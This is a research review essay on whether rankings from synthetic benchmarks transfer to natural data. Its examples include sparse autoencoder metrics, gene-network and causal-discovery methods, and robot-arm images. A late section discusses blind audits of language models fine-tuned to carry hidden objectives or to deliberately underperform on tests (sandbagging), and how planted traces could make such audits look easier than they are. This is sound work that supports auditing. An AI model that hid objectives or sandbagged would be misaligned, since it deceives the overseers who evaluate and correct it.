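In May 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six SAEBench metrics. He used the SynthSAEBench generator he had built with Garriga-Alonso. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs at seven L0 settings from 15 to 45. He measured true recovery with SynthSAEBench's own scores, MCC for directions and F1 for detection.

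He then built imitations of the SAEBench tasks from planted features:

- For sparse probing, 92 tasks ask whether a feature or a combination of features is active. The combinations stand for concepts such as "the letter L", which a network might store as separate features for the capital and lowercase letters.
- For TPP, 60 groups of four sibling features take the place of professions.
- For SCR, 9 to 12 pairs of features from different family trees take the place of profession and gender.

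Chanin assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 planted features and cannot learn the rest. Tasks about the rarer features serve as negative controls, because a metric's score on them should not depend on how well the SAE recovered the common ones. He could not build such tasks for SCR because the rarer features hardly ever occur together. The test also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and the "perfect oracle", whose activations match the planted ones exactly.

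The table shows the rank correlation between each proxy score and the MCC across the 35 trained SAEs, averaged over three sets of generated tasks.

| Score | Planted features in the task | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | Single, within reach | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| | Combined, within reach | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| | Single, out of reach | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
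| | Combined, out of reach | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | Within reach | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| | Out of reach | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | Within reach | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. Its scores rose with true recovery for features within reach, but not for most of the negative controls. However, the correlation of +0.87 is for 16 latents, and the correlations are lower with one latent, the setting the SAEBench paper focuses on. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between SAEs once they are fairly good. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features within reach, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

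The result also depends on the definition of recovery. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either the MCC or F1. For single features and 16 latents, sparse probing correlated at +0.49 with the MCC but −0.22 with F1. A latent that is active too often gets a low F1, but the classifier in sparse probing can compensate by learning its own threshold. A good sparse-probing score is therefore poor evidence that a latent is active only when its feature is present.

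When the tester deleted 10 latents, which the audit treats as the standard setting, TPP had no relation to the MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1. It did better with more deletions, but it failed its negative control because, at every setting, it tracked recovery more closely on features out of the SAE's reach than on features within it. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes the two kinds of feature.

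SCR looked reasonable with 10 deletions, but with 50 or more, better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10, it failed the oracle control, because the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE stores each feature in one latent. If the spurious concept is a single feature, one deletion removes it, and the other nine can only remove other information, perhaps including information about the target. An SAE that spreads the spurious concept over ten latents benefits from all ten deletions. Deleting 500 latents, about 12% of the dictionary, would make this problem much worse.

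The 35 SAEs are variants of five designs at neighbouring settings, so they provide less evidence than 35 unrelated SAEs would. But the oracle's result doesn't depend on a correlation.

### The same scores on a language model

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also tests the metrics on Gemma 2 2B, where the ground truth is unknown. Chanin first scored the same published SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in its score was noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Because he estimated *s* from only five runs, two SAEs must differ by 2.78 × *s*√2, or about 3.9*s*, before a single run of each is good evidence that one is better.

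| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. A newer version of sparse probing, sae-probes, is much more precise than the original. It uses many more datasets and tunes its classifier more carefully.

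Chanin then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored them at 28 points during training. SCR with 10 deletions fell in two of the four, and both SCR and TPP fell in all four with 50 or more deletions. This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that both scores rise on average during training. But their SAEs were trained on only about 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their SCR score within the first 20 million, while Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million. The findings could both be right if the scores rise quickly and then slowly decline.

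Chanin's data support the claim that further training lowers the score. They don't support his statement that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, because his trends leave out the untrained starting point. In a separate check with 10 deletions, an SAE with random weights got an SCR score of about zero, compared with 0.21 for the original.

A falling score also counts against a metric only if the SAE is improving, which nobody can check directly on Gemma. Better reconstruction would not prove that the SAE had improved, since Matching Pursuit reconstructed planted data well even though its latents were poor. However, sparse probing and several other scores rose throughout the same training runs, so the SAEs probably were improving.

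The evidence from planted features and from Gemma agrees only in part:

| Score | Correlation with MCC on planted features within reach | SAEs on Gemma whose score fell during training |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.48 to +0.87 | 0 of 4 |
| SCR, 10 deleted | +0.65 | 2 of 4 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | −0.64 | 4 of 4 |
| TPP, 10 deleted | −0.03 | 0 of 4 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | +0.60 | 4 of 4 |

In both tests, sparse probing was usable and SCR with many deletions was misleading. The results for TPP differed: it looked better with 500 deletions on planted data, but better with 10 on Gemma. One reason may be that the SAEs on Gemma had 32,768 latents, so 500 deletions removed only 1.5% of them. Someone who ran only one of these experiments could have recommended a setting that looked worse in the other. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP, which is reasonable because neither has a setting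 that does well in both tests.

SCR and TPP can still detect a fault that sparse probing misses. Chanin shuffled the directions of a working SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score only moved from 0.858 to 0.857, because it uses only the activations, while SCR and TPP both fell to about zero. The MCC would also miss this fault, because it compares the set of directions regardless of which latent each belongs to. RAVEL, another SAEBench metric, fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and has far less noise than SCR or TPP, so it is a better choice for detecting this fault.

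Developers usually compare SAEs that differ from each other much less than a working SAE differs from a shuffled one. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and one of RAVEL's scores. On nine scores, a different variant did best from each starting point, though Chanin notes that choosing winners at random would quite often produce at least that many such scores.

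### Changing the generator

Chanin repeated the planted test on three variants of the generator, training five new SAEs for each. In one variant the features' strengths varied more, in another features were half as common, and in the third they were 1.5 times as common. The table gives each score's correlation with the MCC among trained SAEs. SCR uses 10 deletions, and sparse probing uses 16 latents on single features within reach.

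| Generator | Trained SAEs | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Strengths vary more | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features half as common | 5 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features 1.5 times as common | 5 | −0.10 | +1.00 |

A researcher who tested SCR only on the variant with more varied strengths would have concluded that it ranks SAEs almost perfectly, while one who used only the variant with more common features would have found it useless. Each variant changes only one property of the generator, but a language model differs from all of them in many ways at once. A good correlation on one generator is therefore weak evidence of how a metric will behave on a language model.

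The size of the swing is uncertain because Chanin trained only five SAEs per variant, and a rank correlation over five items is very unstable. If SCR had no relation to recovery in either of two variants, their correlations would still differ by 1.0 or more about one time in five. The gap between +0.90 and −0.10 is also the widest of three possible comparisons. Chanin argues that the swing is too large to come from the choice of tasks, but he acknowledges among his limitations that it combines real differences between generators with noise from using a single set of tasks for each variant. Training 35 SAEs on every variant would show how much of the swing is real.

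The correlation for sparse probing varied just as widely, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between L0 and the MCC in that variant, not to a failure of the metric. The correlation was never negative, so the evidence for sparse probing is more consistent in direction than in strength.

The results of the negative controls also changed. With the oracle and damaged SAEs included, the correlation between MCC and sparse probing on single out-of-reach features was +0.23 on the standard generator, but +0.73 when features were 1.5 times as common. Chanin's explanation is that if a feature occurs often enough, a classifier can detect it without a dedicated latent by using other latents that tend to be active at the same time. Sparse probing had therefore passed this control partly because rare features were very rare in the standard generator. Nobody knows how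 common the missing features are in a language model.

### Metrics that need language

Two of the six metrics could not be tested on planted features. One is automated interpretability, in which one language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. A planted feature is only a random direction with a number, so there is no text from which to write a description.

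RAVEL edits latents to change one fact in a model's output while leaving related facts alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The generator produces activations without a model, so there are no answers for the edit to change. RAVEL and automated interpretability both had low noise on Gemma, but a repeatable score does not necessarily measure recovery. For example, automated interpretability gave the shuffled SAE the same score as the original, 0.79.

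Chanin says that passing does not prove a metric correct on language models, even for the metrics he could test. His experiments on training used only Gemma 2 2B, and all the planted tests used one family of generators. The planted tasks also replaced SAEBench's texts, so they could not test whether those texts were well chosen. SCR and TPP each use two collections, professional biographies and Amazon reviews. A score could track recovery perfectly on planted features and still mislead if an SAE handles gender or product categories differently from most other concepts.

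## Whether methods that win on planted data also win on natural data

Anyone who chooses a method because it did best on planted data assumes that the ranking will hold on natural data. Researchers in several fields have checked this by running the same methods on both kinds of data. Because the natural data lacks a known ground truth, they have to score the results against a substitute, and a poor substitute can make a good method look bad.

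### Substitutes for the natural answer key

For networks, the usual substitute is metadata, or recorded facts about the nodes, such as each person's department. A tester has an algorithm group the nodes by their links, then checks whether the groups match the departments. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue against treating metadata as ground truth. Nobody knows what process produced the links in a real network, unlike in a planted partition, so the real network has no ground truth to recover. They also prove two theorems against the idea that one algorithm could be best at recovering ground truth in every network.

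A poor match may therefore mean that the algorithm failed, that the network has no groups, or that the groups and the metadata are both real but describe different things, like the two divisions that Decelle and colleagues' algorithm found in the Karate Club network. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared popular algorithms on a collection of real networks and found that none matched the metadata well. This suggests a problem with the metadata, but the algorithms all used only the links and may have shared a weakness.

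For genes, the substitute is usually a database of known links between them. Such databases are incomplete, which makes the scores too low and can change how the methods rank. Suppose two methods each propose 100 links, of which 60 are real for method A and 40 for method B. A database that contains a random half of all real links would contain about 30 of A's and 20 of B's, so A would still lead. Now suppose the database contains 80% of the real links among well-studied genes but only 20% of the others.

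| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Real links among well-studied genes | 10 | 35 |
| Real links among other genes | 50 | 5 |
| Links that the database confirms | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 | 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 |

B now looks better, although A found 50% more real links. This kind of gap is realistic. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) notes that recorded links are often biased towards better-studied systems and pathways.

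### The DREAM5 contest

A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes control which others. Each link runs from a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, to a gene it controls. Methods estimate these links from measurements of gene activity.

In 2010 the DREAM5 contest compared such methods on simulated and real data. The organisers gave each team four tables of gene activity and a list of the transcription factors, and asked for a ranked list of regulatory links. They revealed only after the deadline that one table came from a simulated network. The others came from yeast and the bacteria *E. coli* and *S. aureus*. One team reports in its paper, *TIGRESS*, that it had to choose its settings arbitrarily because it had no answer key to tune them on. A biologist working with natural data has no answer key either.

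In *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012) assessed more than 30 methods from the contest. For the real organisms, the answer key consisted of links that earlier experiments had verified.

*ComHub*, a later study, combined the predictions of 35 DREAM5 methods to estimate how many targets each transcription factor has. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the answer key for the simulated network, but only 0.38 for *E. coli*. Real data may be harder, but the *E. coli* key will also list more targets for transcription factors that biologists have studied intensively, so even a perfect method might not match it closely.

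The record of *E. coli* links was far from complete. Marbach and colleagues tested 53 predicted links that nobody had observed before, and the results supported 23 of them (43%). Scoring that treated every unrecorded link as an error would have marked all 53 wrong. If 43% of all predictions counted as errors were real, a method with an apparent precision of 50% would have a true precision of about 72%. This is only a rough estimate, because the 53 links may not be typical.

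The rankings were unstable too. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, a review, reports that no single method was best in all the DREAM challenges. Combining the entries worked about as well as the best single entry, even when some of them were poor, which is useful when one cannot tell in advance which method will win. In the *ComHub* experiment, combining six randomly chosen methods gave on average 85% of the highest correlation for *E. coli* and 90% for the simulated network.

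### From synthetic networks to real cells

Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data*, tested 12 methods with a framework called BEELINE. They used three kinds of data on gene activity in single cells:

- **Synthetic networks.** The researchers took six small artificial networks, turned each into a set of equations and ran thousands of noisy simulations. They took one cell from each simulation.
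- **Curated models.** They did the same with four published models of real processes, such as the development of blood cells.
- **Real cells.** They used five sets of measurements from human and mouse cells, covering seven cell types.

They scored the simulated data mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a method's precision at every cut-off. They divided this area by the value for random guessing, so a method that does no better than chance scores 1. For real cells they used the early precision ratio. If the answer key has 500 links, this ratio is the precision of the method's top 500 predictions divided by the precision of random guesses.

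The best methods on the synthetic networks were SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE. On the curated models, all three were close to random, and the best methods were PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2. Only PIDC and PPCOR were in the top five on both. Two random sets of five from the 12 methods would also share about two on average, so by this measure the synthetic ranking did not predict the ranking on the curated models, even though those are planted data too.

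The three methods that won on synthetic networks all use the order of cells in time. For these networks, Pratapa and colleagues supplied the exact time at which they took each cell from the simulation. For the curated models, they supplied times that a program estimated from the cells, as a biologist would have to do with real cells. When they shuffled the times in the synthetic data, performance fell, most of all for these three methods. Much of their advantage therefore seems to have come from information that nobody has about natural data. The synthetic networks also had simpler paths of development, which may have helped.

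Each of the three winners had already produced rather different networks when given several data sets from the same synthetic network, a warning sign that could be seen without an answer key. The median overlap between a method's networks was at most 0.35 for each of the three, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for both PIDC and PPCOR.

The ranking on curated models carried over to real cells much better. The final comparison included six methods, and the top three were again PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2. A random ranking would put the same three on top one time in 20. PPCOR had been among the top four on both kinds of simulated data but was only slightly better than random on real cells.

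This was a limited test of transfer because the researchers had used the simulated data to choose which methods to run on real cells. They would have missed a method that failed on all the planted data but worked on real cells. They also chose the settings that scored best against each answer key, so users without a key should expect worse results.

Even the winners did poorly. When the key came from the same type of cell, most methods had an early precision ratio close to 1, and none exceeded 1.5. The density of the keys explains some of these low scores. In the densest key, 58% of all possible links were present, so a perfect method could have scored only 1/0.58, or 1.7. In the sparsest, 8% were present and the maximum was 12.5, so density does not explain the poor results there.

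Flaws in the answer keys may partly explain the poor results. The keys came from ChIP-seq, a technique that finds where a transcription factor attaches to DNA. A transcription factor can attach near a gene without affecting it, so a key may include a link that a method is right to leave out. *PSGRN*, a paper on a later method that used the same keys, adds that the binding data sometimes came from a closely related cell type.

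One kind of failure did carry over from the curated models to real cells. In the curated models, many of the false links among the top predictions connected gene A directly to gene C when A controlled B and B controlled C. On real cells, the methods typically scored higher against STRING, a database that includes indirect relationships, than against a ChIP-seq reference network with a similar number of links. Pratapa and colleagues took this as a sign that the methods were again reporting many indirect links. On these data, unlike in DREAM5, combining methods did not systematically beat the best single method.

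### How simulated data gave away the causes

Causal discovery methods are meant to infer from data which variables influence which others. Their developers have mostly tested them on simulated data, which can reveal the right answer by accident.

In a simple causal chain, A influences B and B influences C. The generator draws A from a bell curve with a variance of 1. It adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to A to get B, then adds fresh noise of the same kind to B to get C. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

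Without that clue, we couldn't determine the direction. A chain in which C influenced B and B influenced A could produce exactly the same correlations, and A would again add no information about C once we knew B. When the noise follows bell curves of unknown width, no amount of data can distinguish the two chains.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that typical generators give this clue. These generators draw the strength of each influence at random, with a size between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these sizes are above 1, which makes the effect more variable than its cause unless the two are also connected in some other way. Variation also accumulates along a chain. Reisach and colleagues measured the clue by "varsortability", the share of causal paths that lead from a less variable to a more variable quantity. Their simulated data averaged above 0.94,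 where chance would give 0.5.

They then built a deliberately simple method, sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops the links that contribute little. On simulated data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-regarded algorithms. They next rescaled every variable to the same variance, which does not change what causes what. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse, and sortnregress did about as well as a random ordering. Another version of GOLEM improved but still did not recover the correct graph.

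In real data, the variance depends on the units. Recording A in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and would put A last in the example. In a real protein-signalling data set, varsortability was only 0.57, and the researchers did not see the consistent pattern of winners they had found in simulations.

Rescaling does not completely remove the clue. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C, whatever the units. The correlations rise along the chain because the share of each variable's variation that comes from the previous variable grows. A rule that picks the direction of rising correlations can therefore beat chance on data from this type of generator.

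This fault distorts rankings more than making the test too easy for every method would. Methods that ignore the scale of the data gain nothing from the variances, so the test favours scale-sensitive methods for a reason unrelated to causal discovery.

### Causal methods on real gene perturbations

An experiment can settle the direction of a chain. If A influences B and B influences C, then reducing B changes C but not A. Biologists can run such experiments on thousands of cells at once by using CRISPR to turn down a different gene in each group. Methods that use these perturbations should therefore have an advantage over methods that use only data from undisturbed cells.

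Chevalley and colleagues tested this on two human cell lines, with about 163,000 cells from each. The experiments had turned down 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other. The researchers compared the predicted links with biological databases, but relied mainly on the perturbations themselves. They kept back 20% of the cells for this purpose and calculated two scores:

- **Average shift.** For every predicted link from A to B, they measured how far the activity of B shifted when the experiment turned A down.
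- **False omissions.** They sampled pairs that a method had left unconnected and counted how often turning down one gene significantly changed the other.

In a check of the scores on simulated data, similar to Chanin's check of proxy metrics for SAEs, the average shift agreed well with the number of errors in the predicted network, but the check used one generator and one causal method. The scores cannot distinguish direct from indirect influences, since turning down A shifts C even if A influences C only through B.

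Methods that used the perturbations did no better overall than those that did not. For example, GIES, a version of GES that can use perturbations, did not beat GES on either cell line. The same three methods led on both lines: GRNBoost, which makes no causal assumptions; DCDI-G, which uses perturbations; and sortnregress.

Sortnregress was designed to expose a flaw in simulated data, so its strong performance on real genes is surprising. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that the variances contain useful information that most methods neglect. The score may also have favored sortnregress, which draws links only towards genes with higher variance. The activity of such genes can shift further, which would raise the average shift.

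The method rankings also differed between the two natural data sets. GES came fifth of 12 on one cell line and eleventh on the other. The rank correlation between the two full rankings is 0.52, so no planted ranking could have matched both closely. Shi and colleagues' rankings of topic models differed between collections of real text too.

Chevalley and colleagues contrast their findings with results on synthetic benchmarks, but they did not run the full set of methods on synthetic data. The number of genes may also contribute to the contrast. Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on smaller groups and joined the results, which can hide a common cause that lies outside a group. A fair comparison needs planted and natural data of similar size and quality.

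Sprengel and Velten (2026) came closer to this in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. They ran five methods on both simulated genes and real melanoma cells, and a sixth on the real cells only. In the simulations, they varied the number of genes and whether the data contained measurement noise matched to features of real data, such as the share of zeros.

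| Data | Best methods |
|---|---|
| 10 simulated genes, no measurement noise | AVICI and DCDI |
| 10 simulated genes, with noise | GIES |
| 40 simulated genes, no measurement noise | DCDI |
| 40 simulated genes, with noise | Mean Difference |
| 40 real genes | Mean Difference |

AVICI and DCDI, two neural network methods, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on noise-free data for ten genes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to precision than to recall. Both did much worse once the data contained noise. Noise hardly affected Mean Difference, which links gene A to gene B if turning down A changes the average activity of B. Its results were never perfect, because it includes indirect effects.

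The method that won on the real cells also won in only one simulation, the one closest to the real experiment. This is encouraging, because researchers can measure the number of genes and much of the noise in natural data and set the generator to match. Simon and colleagues' prediction of dead latents worked for a similar reason, as it relied on a quantity they could measure in real models.

However, Mean Difference's winning score in the main tests on real cells is partly circular. Sprengel and Velten scored each network by whether its links matched changes in gene activity after a perturbation, and Mean Difference builds its network from those same changes. A check against known sets of related genes avoids this problem. Mean Difference again came first, but all the methods scored between 0.13 and 0.27, and random guessing would score 0.13.

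Flaws in the answer key probably don't explain all of the methods' low accuracy on real cells. When Sprengel and Velten used all 221 perturbed genes that passed their quality checks, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of their links. Measuring this overlap requires no key, and two networks that differ so much cannot both be close to complete and correct.

One failure in the comparison also carried over to natural data. On simulated data, GRNBoost2 often found the right pair of genes but reversed the direction of the link. On the melanoma cells, it placed some genes upstream of the well-studied gene STAT1, although biologists generally place them downstream.

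### One robot arm in three sets of images

The comparisons so far all had doubtful answer keys for natural data. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, avoided this by building the natural scene themselves. A robot arm held an object inside a closed box while cameras photographed it. They controlled seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's height, the background colour, and the positions of the arm's two joints. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations, then made two computer-generated versions of the whole set, one simply drawn and one so realistic that people could hardly distinguish it from the photographs.

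Gondal and colleagues tested the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had studied. Each method trains a neural network to compress an image into a few numbers, ideally one for each factor. Training each method with five settings, three random seeds and three sets of images produced 270 networks.

Networks trained on computer-generated images did poorly on photographs, but the choice of method and settings carried over much better. The researchers selected the combination that scored best in simulation, trained it on photographs, and compared it with a random combination. The selected combination would win half the time if nothing transferred. It won 72% of the time when they selected it using realistic simulated images and 78% when they used simple ones.

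Surprisingly, the simple drawings worked at least as well. With only 30 combinations of method and settings, the gap between 72% and 78% may be due to chance, but the result suggests that visual realism mattered little for choosing among these methods. In the gene studies, by contrast, measurement noise and the use of exact times changed which method won. A generator needs to reproduce whatever affects some methods more than others.

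Settings had transferred less well between data sets in Locatello and colleagues' study, but those data sets showed different objects and factors. The three sets of robot images shared all seven factors. Since no method can find the factors in arbitrary data without a suitable built-in preference, using a simulation with the right factors seems to be a good way to choose that preference.

The answer key for the photographs is complete and exact, so errors in it cannot explain any disagreement. But the key is this good because the researchers controlled the scene. They chose the factors, varied them independently and shut out stray light. Their experiment therefore tested whether findings from computer graphics hold for camera images, and it provides little evidence about natural scenes whose factors nobody knows.

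### Behaviours implanted in language models

Researchers can also plant a behaviour, such as a hidden objective, in a language model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). Auditors who do not know the objective then try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately do badly on tests.

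The testers know which objectives they planted, but nobody has a list of the hidden objectives that a model picked up in ordinary training. The share of those that the same auditors would find is therefore unknown. The result carries over to natural objectives only if they are about as easy to detect as planted ones.

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than natural ones. The title of a paper by Minder and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gives one reason. If fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changes a model's activations in a recognisable way, an auditor who compares the model before and after fine-tuning may be able to identify the topic of the examples without finding the behaviour itself. A behaviour that a model learned gradually, along with everything else, may leave no such trace. Like the growing variances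 in simulated causal data, the trace would be a by-product of how the testers planted the answer.

Testers could check for this by mixing the special examples with a large amount of ordinary text. If auditors then failed much more often, their earlier success probably depended on the trace. Until testers do this check, an auditing method's failure on implanted behaviours is more informative than its success, provided that implanted behaviours are also easier to find than natural ones in other respects.

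### Comparing the fields

The table includes the earlier comparisons for topic models and SAEs, and separates the transfer of recovery rates, rankings and kinds of failure.

| Field | What testers planted | Substitute for natural truth | Did rates transfer? | Did rankings transfer? | Did failures transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene networks (DREAM5) | Links in a simulated network | Experimentally verified links | No, though the key was incomplete | No method was best in all DREAM challenges | Not established |
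| Gene networks (BEELINE) | Links in synthetic networks and curated models | Protein-binding data and interaction databases | No, results on real cells were often near chance | Top three did from curated models, but not from synthetic networks | Yes, indirect links |
| Causal discovery (simulated variables) | Influences between variables | A protein-signalling data set | Not established | No, growing variances had favoured some methods | Not established |
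| Causal discovery (gene perturbations) | Links between simulated genes | Effects of perturbations, and gene databases | No, most methods were near chance | Only the winner of the noisy 40-gene simulation | Yes, reversed links |
| Image factors | Seven factors in computer-generated images | The same seven factors, set by machine | Unclear, as scores varied widely | Largely | Not established |
| Language model behaviours | Hidden objectives and deliberate underperformance | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
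| Topic models | A topic for every word | Categories assigned by people | Not established | On one collection, but real collections differed | Partly, the effects of short texts and stopwords |
| Sparse autoencoders | Directions in synthetic activations | Proxy metrics | Unknown | Partly | Several familiar patterns, all known beforehand |
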